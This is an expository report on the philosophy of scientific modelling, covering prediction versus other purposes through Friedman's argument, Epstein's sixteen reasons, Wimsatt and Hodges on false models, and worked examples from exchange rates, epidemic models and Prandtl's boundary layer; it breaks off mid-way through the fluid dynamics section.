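# Purposes of scientific modelling other than prediction, and which of them AI timeline and risk models serve

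## What is a scientific model, and why is prediction taken as its test?

A scientific model is a simplified stand-in that people study to learn about something else. It may be a set of equations, a computer program, a diagram, or an object such as the small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel. The thing it represents, real or imagined, is its *target*. Climate scientists model the atmosphere and economists model markets. More recently, people have built models of when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and how much harm it might do. People new to such a model usually want to know whether its forecasts come true. The economist Milton Friedman argued that little else matters when judging a theory, but many modellers disagree.

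### A drive to the airport

Suppose a family wants to know how long it takes to drive to the airport. The route has 50 kilometres of motorway and 10 kilometres of town streets, and at the far end they have to park and walk to the terminal. One line of arithmetic makes a usable model:

$$T = 60\left(\frac{50}{v_m} + \frac{10}{v_t}\right) + p$$

Here $T$ is the total time in minutes, $v_m$ and $v_t$ are the speeds on the motorway and in town in kilometres per hour, and $p$ is the number of minutes for parking and walking. The adjustable numbers $v_m$, $v_t$ and $p$ are the model's *parameters*. With speeds of 100 and 30 kilometres per hour and ten minutes for parking and walking, the formula gives 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 minutes.

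Taken literally, the formula describes a car journey poorly. It uses a single speed, which no car holds across a town, and it leaves out the driver, the weather and the car's colour. Such deliberate falsehoods and omissions are called *idealizations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes omission from distortion. A model of the planets that tracks only their positions omits their other properties, whereas a model of an ice rink without friction describes the rink falsely. Modellers can often correct a distortion later, by adding friction to the rink model, for example, though some philosophers hold that certain distortions cannot be removed without wrecking the model.

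Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, a survey of the philosophical literature, reports a test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization (a false simplifying assumption) harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the value the model gives. The family's assumption of a steady speed in town is harmless by this test, because the trip takes just as long if the car stops and starts but keeps the same average speed. The assumption that the average is the same at five in the morning and five in the afternoon is not harmless.

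The family can find out which assumptions matter by running a *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the assumptions and seeing how much the result changes. Suppose they think the motorway speed could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the town speed from 15 to 40, and the parking time from 5 to 20 minutes. Varying the motorway speed across its whole range, while keeping the other assumptions at their first values, changes the total by about 6 minutes. Doing the same for parking changes it by 15 minutes, and for the town speed by 25. If they have time to check one thing before leaving, it should be the traffic in town. Epstein, who builds social simulations, counts this kind of analysis as a main advantage of writing a model down in his lecture *Why Model?* (2008). On his view, anyone who says "allow about an hour" is already using a model, but its assumptions are hidden, so nobody can vary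 them one at a time.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* varies all the parameters together. A computer draws each one at random from its range, calculates the trip time, and repeats this many thousands of times. If every value in each range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the average trip takes about 66 minutes, and the trip takes longer than 75 minutes in roughly 16 runs out of 100. These results describe the ranges the family entered, which may differ from real conditions. If the queue for the car park sometimes lasts 45 minutes but the family's range doesn't go that high, more runs won't reveal it.

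### Output, fit and prediction

The sentence "the model predicts an hour" is ambiguous, which causes much confusion about models. It may mean only that the formula gives 60 when someone enters 100, 30 and 10. This result is the model's *output*, and every model that computes anything has an output.

Or it may mean that the model *fits*. The family has logged its last ten trips and adjusted the town speed until the formula roughly reproduces them.

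Or it may mean that on Thursday night they write down how long Friday's trip will take, and that such estimates are regularly close enough for them to catch their planes. Only this counts as *prediction* in the rest of this report, where the word means reliably anticipating facts that the modeller does not yet know. The facts need not lie in the future. An astronomer who works out where an unseen planet must be has predicted something, although the planet was already there. A prediction about the future is a *forecast*.

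It is much easier to make a model fit existing data than to make it predict new data. If the family's formula had a separate town speed for each of the ten trips, it would match the log perfectly but give no guidance about the eleventh. A better method is to set some data aside, adjust the model on the rest and then test it on the reserved data. But a modeller who gets a bad result can still change the model and try again, and after a few rounds the reserved data have shaped the model too. Philosophers use a related term, *accommodation*, for a consequence of a theory that people had already verified when they built the theory. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence counts for more when a theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that philosophers have written a great deal about whether,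 and why, this view is true.

### Exchange rates in the 1970s

The best-known demonstration of the gap between fit and prediction comes from economics. By the end of the 1970s economists had several models of exchange rates that fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, took three leading ones and asked how they would have done on months outside the data used to set their parameters. All three are versions of one equation:

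$$s = a_0 + a_1(m - m^*) + a_2(y - y^*) + a_3(r - r^*) + a_4(\pi - \pi^*) + a_5B + a_6B^* + u$$

The left side is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency. The right side contains the logarithms of the money supply ($m$) and real income ($y$), the short-term interest rate ($r$), expected long-run inflation ($\pi$) and the accumulated trade balance ($B$). A star marks the foreign country's values, and $u$ is the part the other terms don't explain. The simplest of the three models includes only money, income and interest rates. The next adds expected inflation, and the most elaborate also adds the trade balance.

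The benchmark was a *random walk*, which here means the rule that the best guess for any future exchange rate is today's rate. The rule contains no economics and has no parameters to estimate.

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the period of floating currencies began, to June 1981. They estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and forecast exchange rates one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, re-estimating the models and forecasting again, until the data ended. Forecasting with the economic models requires future money supplies and interest rates, which a modeller at the time would have had to guess. Meese and Rogoff used the values that actually occurred, which gave these models a large advantage and meant that bad guesses about the inputs could not explain a failure. They scored each method mainly by its root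 mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Because the rates are in logarithms, the result can be read roughly as a percentage.

In the main comparison, none of the three models beat the random walk at any horizon, whether for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen or a trade-weighted basket of currencies. In one set of variants, which used price levels in place of money supplies, the economic models had errors between 15.25 and 17.52 per cent for the dollar–mark rate twelve months ahead, against 12.98 per cent for the random walk. A few other variants beat the random walk in some cases, but none did so consistently. The most elaborate model, with a different stand-in for expected inflation, beat it by about 2 per cent on the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. The random walk's own forecasts were also poor, with an error of 18.3 per cent on the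 yen at twelve months.

The exchange rates were already on record when Meese and Rogoff did the work, so by the strict definition this was not a test of prediction. But hindsight mostly gave the models an advantage, which makes their failure stronger evidence than a success would have been. Meese and Rogoff considered oil shocks, policy changes and faulty equations for the demand for money as possible causes, but reached no firm conclusion. *Was It Real?* (1985), their follow-up, used a better statistical test and found that the models did "somewhat less badly" in later data. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list more recent papers in which models with a Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates, forecast better than the random walk. Exchange rates may therefore be possible to forecast, but the old models' good fit was no evidence that they could do it.

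### Friedman's argument

Friedman made the general case for prediction as the test of a theory in a 1953 essay. Critics had complained that economic theory misrepresented business, because real managers do not draw up schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue and set output where the two meet. Friedman replied that the complaint was irrelevant, without claiming that managers actually do this.

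Friedman's main example is a falling ball. In a vacuum, a dropped object covers a distance of $\frac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball dropped from a roof falls through air, at a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought it foolish to ask, by itself, whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to apply, because the answer can't be found from the number alone. Dropping the ball shows that the formula works for it, and dropping a feather through the same air shows that it doesn't work for the feather. The formula also does worse for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet than for one dropped from the roof, even though the air at that height is thinner and so closer to a vacuum.

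From cases like this he drew a general argument. Any theory's assumptions are false if one reads them as full descriptions, so falsehood alone cannot separate bad theories from good ones. What matters is whether the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the purpose in hand. The only way to learn that is to see whether the theory gives accurate enough predictions about the things it is meant to explain. The test by assumptions then collapses into the test by predictions. An expert billiard player shoots *as if* solving equations of motion, and one can predict the shots well on that basis without believing that any equations pass through the player's head. Firms, likewise, may behave as if they were calculating how to maximize their returns. Friedman went further and held that important theories will tend to have wildly unrealistic assumptions, since a theory is important when it accounts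 for a great deal with very little. (He did add that unrealistic assumptions are no guarantee of an important theory.)

The strongest argument for this position is that prediction leaves the least room for self-deception, because nobody can tune a model to match a fact that nobody knows yet. A modeller who already knows the answer can, in good faith, keep adjusting the model until it looks right. Requiring plausible assumptions does little to prevent this, because people easily find their own assumptions plausible. The exchange-rate models had theoretical support and fit the sample decently, but tests on data from outside the sample showed how little that helped with forecasting.

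Still, even if assumptions only need to be close enough for the purpose, predictions may not be the only way to tell whether they are. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguished assumptions that generate the hypothesis from auxiliary assumptions, which describe the conditions of the test. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, every test result carries less weight. Suppose an economist tests a theory of prices on the assumption that nothing else changed that year, when a war had broken out. Whether the prediction comes true or fails, the economist learns little until somebody checks the assumption.

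Friedman's method also depends on repeated observation. We know that the formula works for balls and not for feathers because people have dropped many of both. Friedman treated the list of circumstances in which a theory works as part of the theory, to be extended as experience accumulates. If the event being modelled has happened once or never, there is no such experience, and we may have little to examine besides the model's assumptions.

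### Explaining without predicting, and the reverse

Another reply to Friedman is that scientists want to explain things as well as predict them, and can often do one without the other. Epstein gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when and where the next one will strike. Electrostatics likewise explains lightning without predicting the next bolt, and the theory of evolution explains how species arise although biologists cannot predict next year's strain of flu. All three theories would fail a test that required dated forecasts.

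The gas laws are the opposite case. At a fixed pressure, the volume of a gas rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. Experimenters could use this to make predictions long before anyone could explain it by molecules striking the walls of the container. A more disputed example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, from which its makers derived many of the electrical properties of neurons. Bokulich reports the philosopher Carl Craver's verdict that the model nonetheless explained nothing, because it did not correctly describe the underlying mechanism. Others, including Bokulich, require less. She holds that a model explains when it captures how the target would have behaved had things been different, provided someone has also shown where the model is a fair guide to its target. The airport family's formula could meet that standard, at least for the question of how much a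 jam in town would delay them. The plain average of their ten logged trips might forecast Friday's trip just as well, but they could not use it to answer that question.

Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, rejected this view. They objected that playing down prediction goes against centuries of scientific practice, and suspected that it came from a needless worry about defending simulations that do not forecast. Heather Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) is milder but similarly argues that explanations that cannot generate predictions are scientifically suspect, because predictions check our imaginations. Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, replied that one cannot settle the dispute without saying what "prediction" means.

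That seems right, and it resolves much of the disagreement. Plate tectonics doesn't give the dates of earthquakes, but it does imply that most of them will occur along the edges of plates, including edges nobody has surveyed yet, and anyone can check this. So Epstein's examples count against the demand that a model predict particular events, but his critics have the stronger case that a good explanation must still be tested against facts its author didn't know.

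Epstein answered the demand for forecasts by listing sixteen other reasons to build a model, starting with explanation. Some of the others, such as training practitioners or suggesting new questions, hardly involve a claim about the target that could turn out false. Friedman's test has its faults, but a model could at least fail it. If a model isn't judged by its forecasts, how should it be judged?

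## What reasons for modelling besides prediction have been listed?

Judging a model by something other than its forecasts requires knowing what it is for. The best-known list of possible purposes is Epstein's sixteen reasons, which he gave off the top of his head. Earlier, a philosopher of biology and an analyst at the policy research organisation RAND had each listed ways a model can be useful when everyone knows that it is false or when nobody can check it.

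### The model nobody wrote down

Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is using a model, as is the family who allow about an hour for the airport. He calls such unwritten models *implicit*. Nobody has checked that their assumptions are consistent, worked out what follows from them or compared them with data. An *explicit* model is written in equations or code, so other people can rerun it and argue with it. When sceptics ask whether he can validate his model, Epstein asks whether they can validate theirs. On this view, people can only choose between a written model and an unwritten one. In *Modeling Social Behavior* (2008), a talk from later that year, he added that unwritten models are especially dangerous in social matters, where our intuitions are so powerful.

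This argument answers critics who prefer plain judgement because models rest on assumptions, since judgement rests on assumptions too. It gives much less support to any particular written model, because putting a belief into a program usually means adding to it. Hodges (1991) showed this in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* with the belief that troops in ground combat move more slowly over difficult terrain. A programmer has to grade the terrain and the movement and pick a formula to connect them. These choices are largely arbitrary, so the finished model contains assumptions that nobody held before.

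Writing beliefs down can also show that they don't fit together. Hodges describes simple combat models in which one side withdraws when the odds against it pass some ratio. Each rule is believable by itself, but RAND colleagues found that with the rules combined, tiny changes to some inputs drastically changed the outcome of a battle. That is hard to discover by thinking about the rules one at a time.

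### Epstein's sixteen reasons

Epstein gave his reasons in no particular order. They sort roughly into four groups.

| Group | Reasons to build a model |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain something; bring out the core dynamics of a system; suggest analogies between systems; show that something apparently simple is complex, or the reverse |
| Guiding research | Guide data collection; discover new questions; bring out the core uncertainties; perturb a prevailing theory to see how robust it is; show that prevailing wisdom conflicts with the available data |
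| Informing decisions | Bound outcomes within plausible ranges; offer options during a crisis; demonstrate trade-offs or suggest efficiencies; discipline the policy debate |
| Teaching | Promote a scientific habit of mind; train practitioners; educate the public |

The lecture discusses only a few of these at length, including analogy. Electrostatic attraction and gravity follow laws of the same algebraic form, and many unrelated processes obey the same diffusion equation. Epstein asks whether revolutions, religions and new inventions spread like epidemics. If they do, people who study them can use a powerful existing theory.

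On data collection, Epstein rejects the idea that scientists first gather facts and then build a model to summarise them. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism implied that radio waves exist before anyone looked for them. This is an odd example for a list of reasons *other than* prediction, because it is one of the great predictions in physics. So is his other example, the bending of starlight by gravity. Epstein did say that he was setting prediction aside only in a "bald sense", that of a crystal ball. His list therefore gives alternatives to forecasting particular events, but it includes other kinds of prediction throughout.

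The habit of mind Epstein lists is a firm commitment to "I don't know", to treating all knowledge as open to revision. He thinks it is the most important thing modelling contributes. It differs from the other items because he credits it to the practice of modelling as a whole rather than to any single model, so it can't be used to defend a particular model.

### Wimsatt on false models

*False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (Wimsatt, 1987) focuses more narrowly on how a model known to be false can lead people to a truer one. This depends largely on how the model is false. Models that idealize, or that omit a cause but get the included causes roughly right, are often productive, while models that get the entities themselves wrong rarely are. Wimsatt mainly values being able to trace a bad result to the assumption behind it, because people can then repair that assumption and keep the rest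 of the model.

He lists twelve uses. A crude model can be the first in a series of more realistic ones, suggest alternatives to a favoured hypothesis, or suggest new tests of an established one. It can serve as a simpler setting for questions about a complicated model, or as a special case that any better model ought to reproduce. It can supply the shape of a curve before anyone knows the mechanism. Two false models can mark the extremes between which the real case lies. Several models with different false assumptions can show which results hold in all of them, and so don't depend on any one model's assumptions. In biology, working out how an organism with a different design would fare can help explain the design that evolved. A false model can also be a baseline for judging what other models add, as the random walk was in Meese and Rogoff's study of exchange rates. In the remaining two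 uses, the model serves as a template. People subtract the large effects it captures to see smaller ones, and then estimate how large the missing factor must be.

His example of a template comes from early genetics. When egg or sperm cells form, paired chromosomes swap segments, so two genes that lay on the same chromosome may end up on different ones. This happens more often to genes that lie further apart, and Thomas Hunt Morgan's group used the frequency to map the chromosomes of fruit flies. There was a complication, because a second swap between the same two genes reunites them and the breeder sees no swap at all. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out what breeders should see if swaps happened at random and independently:

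$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2D}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the share of egg or sperm cells in which the two genes have been separated, and $D$ is the distance between them on the map, where 0.01 is one map unit. The formula is false, because one swap tends to prevent others nearby. Wimsatt compared it with data that Hermann Muller published in 1920. In Muller's flies $R$ matched $D$ up to about 23 map units, where Haldane's formula gives only about 19 per cent. The formula's values start to fall noticeably below $D$ at about 5 units. The difference between these two distances, 18 or 19 units, is a rough estimate of how far one swap suppresses others. The formula has no term for that quantity, which was estimated from the formula's failure to fit the data.

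### Hodges on bad models

Hodges lists six legitimate uses for bad models and says how to tell whether a model serves each one. He calls a model bad if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in something it is supposed to represent, or if it is pure conjecture. By his account, most military combat models are bad.

The most modest use is bookkeeping, where a model condenses a mass of data or gives people a reason to keep better records. A model can also be part of an automatic management system. The US Air Force's DRIVE program, for example, scheduled repairs using a model of how often parts fail, even though decades of data contradicted that model. Hodges accepts this as long as somebody judges the schedules by their actual results, because a simulation that shares the model's false assumption can't show whether they work.

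A bad model can also support an argument from a harder case to an easier one, or the reverse. In the combat simulation JANUS, weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. Real combat is harsher, so an exotic weapon that does badly in JANUS will presumably do worse in a real battle. The simulation can therefore give grounds for rejecting a weapon, but not for buying one.

The other three uses are to help people think, to sell an idea and to train people. Some training needs a model that is deliberately unlike the world. Railway simulators that showed telegraph poles going past the side windows distracted trainees because the poles seemed to flicker at certain speeds, so some simulators show black-and-white stripes going past instead.

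Hodges is most critical of the claim that bad models give insight. He writes that a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". He imagines a research team that draws up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers and hires his fifteen-year-old nephew to fill them in. The team then looks for a plausible explanation of each set of numbers and discards the sets it can't explain. Hodges says this would cost less than using an unvalidated combat model and leave the team in the same logical position.

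One might object that the model's numbers, unlike the nephew's, follow from assumptions about combat. Hodges replies that these assumptions contribute less than people suppose, because the builders of combat models mostly check whether the output looks reasonable and change the model if it doesn't. That is a fair complaint about a large program that nobody can follow from end to end, but a much weaker one about a model small enough for a reader to see which assumption produces which result.

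### Which uses need a likeness to the world?

A model used to explain something, bound an outcome or compare policies needs to resemble its target in whatever respects affect the answer. If a trade-off exists only in the model, anyone who acts on it will be misled. JANUS needs a more limited resemblance. Its users have to know that real combat is harsher than the simulation, but they don't need to know by how much.

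Two of Epstein's reasons call for a model that should match a theory, whether or not the theory is accurate. A modeller who wants to show that prevailing wisdom conflicts with the data has to represent that wisdom faithfully, including its mistakes. A modeller who perturbs a theory to see whether its conclusions still hold also has to represent the theory faithfully.

A model doesn't need to resemble the world to raise questions, suggest analogies or help people think, because people will check the resulting ideas against the world afterwards, though a resemblance makes the ideas more likely to be worth checking. When a model is used for training or automatic management, people can judge the trainees or the repair schedules directly. Teaching the public is more demanding than it sounds, because anything the audience takes away as a fact about the world should be true.

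Of the listed purposes, finding the core uncertainties is the easiest to get wrong. A sensitivity analysis ranks the uncertainties in a model, and that ranking holds for the real world only if the model leaves out nothing that matters more.

### One epidemic model, several uses

Epstein counts the epidemic equations of William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick among the models that are "fruitfully wrong", and they show how one model can serve several of these purposes. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, wanted to know whether an epidemic stops only when it runs out of people to infect. They assumed that everyone is equally susceptible at the start and that one infection gives complete immunity. In the simplest version of their model, the population consists of a susceptible fraction $S$, an infected fraction $I$ and a recovered fraction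 $R$ (which here includes those who have died):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

In the first equation, people move from susceptible to infected at a rate proportional to $S$ times $I$, which assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast infection passes between people, and $\gamma$ sets how fast they recover, so an infection lasts $1/\gamma$ days on average. The ratio $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$ is the *basic reproduction number*, the average number of people whom one case infects when everybody is susceptible. It is unrelated to the recovered fraction, despite the shared letter. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that people often credit the 1927 paper with only this version, when it also contains a far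 more general model in which infectiousness varies during an illness.

**The threshold.** The second equation rearranges to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \gamma\,(R_0 S - 1)\,I$$

Since $\gamma$ and $I$ are positive, infections rise when $R_0 S$ is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. At the start $S$ is almost 1, so an epidemic needs $R_0 > 1$. Now suppose that a fraction $v$ of the population is already immune. Then $S = 1 - v$, and infections can't grow if $R_0(1 - v) \le 1$, which means

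$$v \ge 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

This is the *herd immunity threshold*. For $R_0 = 2$ it is one half.

**The final size.** Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 S}$$

Let $z$ be the fraction of the population that catches the disease before the epidemic ends. The susceptible fraction then goes from about 1 to $1 - z$, and the infected fraction starts near zero and returns to zero. Integrating between those two points gives

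$$0 = z + \frac{1}{R_0}\ln(1 - z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

Because $z$ is on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. For $R_0 = 2$, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.63, then 0.72, then 0.76, and eventually settles at 0.80. Diekmann and colleagues point out that the equation has a simple meaning. If 80 per cent of people catch a disease and each passes on two infectious contacts, the average person receives 1.6 of them. The chance of escaping them all is $e^{-1.6}$, or about 20 per cent, which matches the 20 per cent who never catch the disease.

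The table also gives the largest fraction infected at any one time. The formula for this fraction, $1 - (1 + \ln R_0)/R_0$, comes from the same integration, as shown in *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025).

| $R_0$ | Herd immunity threshold | Infected by the end ($z$) | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 6% |
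| 2 | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 30% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 40% |

#### Understanding why epidemics stop

The equations contain two rates and a multiplication, which together imply a critical level that nobody put in. Kermack and McKendrick expressed it as a population density. Below this threshold, an infected newcomer does not start an epidemic. Slightly above it, the epidemic infects about twice the excess. If the threshold is 1,000 people per square kilometre and the actual density is 1,100, about 200 people per square kilometre catch the disease, which leaves the susceptible population roughly as far below the threshold as it began above it. A small rise in density or infectiousness can therefore cause a large outbreak in a town near its threshold. Kermack and McKendrick thought this might help to explain why large epidemics seem to break out with little apparent cause.

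The model also gave them a possible answer to why epidemics end. In the equations, an epidemic ends because each case eventually meets too few susceptible people to replace itself. Two common explanations at the time were that the disease had used up everyone susceptible, or that the germ had grown weaker. Neither happens in the equations, so the end of an epidemic is not evidence for either explanation.

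Kermack and McKendrick compared a curve from the model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and the match is decent. But they wrote that none of their assumptions strictly held, including the assumption that every susceptible rat on the island had an equal chance of catching plague. They also warned readers not to draw conclusions about the actual values of the constants. The match does show that constant rates can produce a curve of roughly this shape without any weakening of the germ.

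#### Deciding what to measure first

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $r = \beta - \gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives $R_0 = 1 + r/\gamma$. Health officials can estimate $r$ from daily case counts, but to calculate $R_0$ they also need $1/\gamma$, the average length of an infection.

An epidemic model can show which data to collect before anyone uses it to forecast. Suppose cases double every five days, which makes $r$ about 0.14 per day. If people stay infectious for four days on average, $R_0$ is 1.55 and the herd immunity threshold is 36 per cent. If they stay infectious for ten days, $R_0$ is 2.39 and the threshold is 58 per cent. Counting cases more carefully won't tell these two apart. That requires measuring the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, for example by tracing contacts.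 *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* describes the same link between growth and $R_0$ more generally.

#### Finding the uncertainty that matters

In the table, errors in $R_0$ affect the final size much more when $R_0$ is close to 1 than when it is large. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.5 adds 40 percentage points to the final size, whereas raising it from 3 to 4 adds about 4. In the larger model in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, which includes hospitals and intensive care, the hospital parameters don't appear in the equation for the final size. They matter to a hospital manager, but not to someone who only wants to know how many people will be infected.

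All of this assumes that the equations have the right form, which may be the larger uncertainty. Estimates of $R_0$ for the virus that causes COVID-19 generally ran from 2.4 to 5.6, which *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* converts into herd immunity thresholds of 58 to 82 per cent. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, dropped the assumption that everyone mixes equally. Very active people catch a disease early and pass it on most, so their immunity does more to slow it, and the threshold fell to about 40 per cent. Letting immunity wane has a more drastic effect, because without intervention the infection then persists indefinitely whenever $R_0$ is above 1. Varying $R_0$ in the original equations would not have revealed either result.

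Comparing several false models, as Wimsatt advises, helps show which results depend on a model's details. The final-size equation still holds if people take a while to become infectious or if infections vary in length. In the simple model, infections also peak when the population reaches herd immunity, but Diekmann and colleagues warn that this is peculiar to that model.

#### Showing a trade-off

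*Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* adds vaccination to the model by changing only the starting conditions. If $R_0 = 2$, an epidemic infects 80 per cent of the population without vaccination. Suppose a quarter of the people are vaccinated beforehand with a perfect vaccine. Each case then infects 1.5 others at first instead of 2. By the table, 58 per cent of the unvaccinated catch the disease, which is 44 per cent of the whole population. The vaccine has therefore prevented infections in 36 per cent of the population, although only 25 per cent received it. About 20 of those 36 percentage points come from vaccinated people who would have caught the disease, and the other 16 from unvaccinated people whom it never reached.

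The equations also show the danger of letting an epidemic run in the hope that it will stop at the threshold. With $R_0 = 2$, infections begin to fall once half the population has had the disease, but so many people are infected at that point that about another 30 per cent of the population catch it before the epidemic ends. *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* proves that this excess never exceeds 29.84 per cent of the population, a maximum reached when $R_0$ is about 2.15.

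The same family of models has a poor record at prediction. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold*, describe the course of COVID-19 as very difficult to predict with mathematical models. One reason is that people differ in how easily they catch the disease. These differences lower both the herd-immunity threshold and the final size of the epidemic, and they are almost impossible to measure. A health ministry that used the table's 80 per cent as a forecast could be badly wrong, but it would still have learned something true about why vaccination protects unvaccinated people.

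### Can a long list excuse any model?

Epstein's list is unranked, and its items overlap. In the epidemic example, finding the core uncertainties and deciding what data to collect were nearly the same task. Vukutu's blog post *What use are models?* gives its own list of eleven purposes and objects that some of Epstein's items are consequences of a purpose rather than purposes, at least for honest modellers. The objection is sound, because a person who builds a model *in order to* show that prevailing wisdom conflicts with the data has settled on the finding before doing the work.

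Some items also contain predictions that are weaker than a dated forecast but can still turn out false. Troitzsch distinguishes predicting what kinds of behaviour a system can show, which kind a particular system will soon show, and what state it will reach. Someone who bounds the size of an epidemic between 58 and 94 per cent is loosely predicting its final state, and is wrong if it stops at 30. Someone who offers a minister three options in a crisis predicts what would follow from each. Modellers can ask for a wider margin of error for these uses, but they still have to let their predictions be checked.

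A bigger worry is that with sixteen reasons to choose from, a modeller never has to admit failure. If the forecast was wrong, the modeller can say the model was meant to educate the public, and if the public learned something untrue, that it was meant to provoke questions. Hodges is stricter and requires a model that is put to a new use to pass the test for that use. For example, an architect's scale model may sell a building very well, but it can't be lived in. Hodges also considers what the model cost. Almost anything can start a discussion or suggest a new question, so a model that has done only that should be compared with the cheapest alternative, which in his example is a teenager with a pen.

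## How can a model mediate between theory and the world?

Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of physics, and Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, argue that models are partly independent of both theory and the world, and that this independence lets people use them as instruments for exploring either one. People can't learn more from a model that only restates a theory or summarises data than from the theory or data itself, but Morrison and Morgan thought that most working models do more than this. They set out their general account in *Models as mediating instruments* (Morgan and Morrison, 1999), a chapter in *Models as Mediators*, the collection of case studies from the natural and social sciences that they edited.

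### Construction, function, representation and learning

On an older view, scientists apply a theory by deduction. A physicist writes down the fundamental laws, adds the circumstances of the case and derives what happens. Heidelberger (2004) rejects this view in *Models in Fluid Dynamics*, though the view does suit simple systems such as a weight on a spring, whose motion follows from Newton's laws in a few lines. Another view starts from measurements instead of laws and treats a model as a pattern in them, like a curve drawn through points.

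Morgan and Morrison begin their alternative with how people construct models. Modellers take some parts from theory and some from data, but they also need parts that come from neither, such as an analogy with a different system or a mathematical shortcut. Two people with the same theory and data could therefore build different models.

The next element is function, which Morgan and Morrison explain by comparing a model to a hammer. A hammer can join a nail to a wall because it is separate from both. Similarly, a modeller can alter a model without altering the theory behind it, see what follows, and compare the result with the theory or the world. If the model were simply part of the theory, it could not help the modeller find where the theory falls short. The independence has to be partial, however, because a model that drew on neither theory nor data would be useless.

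Models also represent part of the world, part of a theory or both, and they need not be faithful copies. In *Models as autonomous agents*, Morrison (1999) gives the example of the electron as a point particle, which resembles no physically realisable object. She asks how people can learn about real systems from a description they know to be false.

Their answer is the last element, learning. People learn by building a model, because they have to decide what goes in and how the parts connect, and by manipulating it afterwards. They learn little by looking at a finished one. Schlimm (2009), in *Learning from the existence of models*, adds that the mere existence of a model can teach something, if it shows that a hypothesis people had ruled out on principle is viable.

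### Prandtl's boundary layer

Morrison's main case is the flow of water or air around a solid body. Nineteenth-century physicists had a well-founded theory of it, the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's mechanics to a fluid with internal friction. But nobody can write down a general solution to these equations. Since water and air have very little friction, the obvious shortcut was to delete the friction terms, which leaves the Euler equations. Mathematicians could solve these for some shapes, but as Jean d'Alembert had already observed in 1768, they imply that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance at all. Engineers, meanwhile, relied on rules of thumb. Heidelberger repeats the chemist Cyril Hinshelwood's complaint that engineers saw things nobody could explain, while mathematicians explained things nobody could see.

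The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl came to the problem in 1901, when he inspected a factory exhaust system that cleared shavings and dust from workbenches (Eckert, 2017, *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*). The system wasted power because the air came away from the walls where the tubes widened. Prandtl fixed the tubes, but kept wondering why a flow leaves a wall instead of following it. He built a water channel to watch vortices peel away from curved bodies, and in 1904 he presented an answer to a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg.

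Prandtl divided the flow in two. Away from the body, he treated the fluid as frictionless, so the Euler equations applied. Next to the surface he put a thin *boundary layer*, in which the speed drops from that of the outer flow to zero at the wall. All the friction that matters is in this layer. For a steady flow in two dimensions, the equations there are

$$\rho\left(u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + v\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}\right) = -\frac{dp}{dx} + k\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial y^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial y} = 0$$

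Here $x$ runs along the wall and $y$ away from it, $u$ and $v$ are the speeds in those directions, $\rho$ is the density, $p$ the pressure and $k$ the viscosity, which measures internal friction. The left side of the first equation is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of fluid, and the right side gives the forces from pressure and friction. The second equation means that fluid is neither created nor destroyed. The speeds $u$ and $v$ are zero at the wall, and far from it $u$ equals $U$, the speed of the outer flow.

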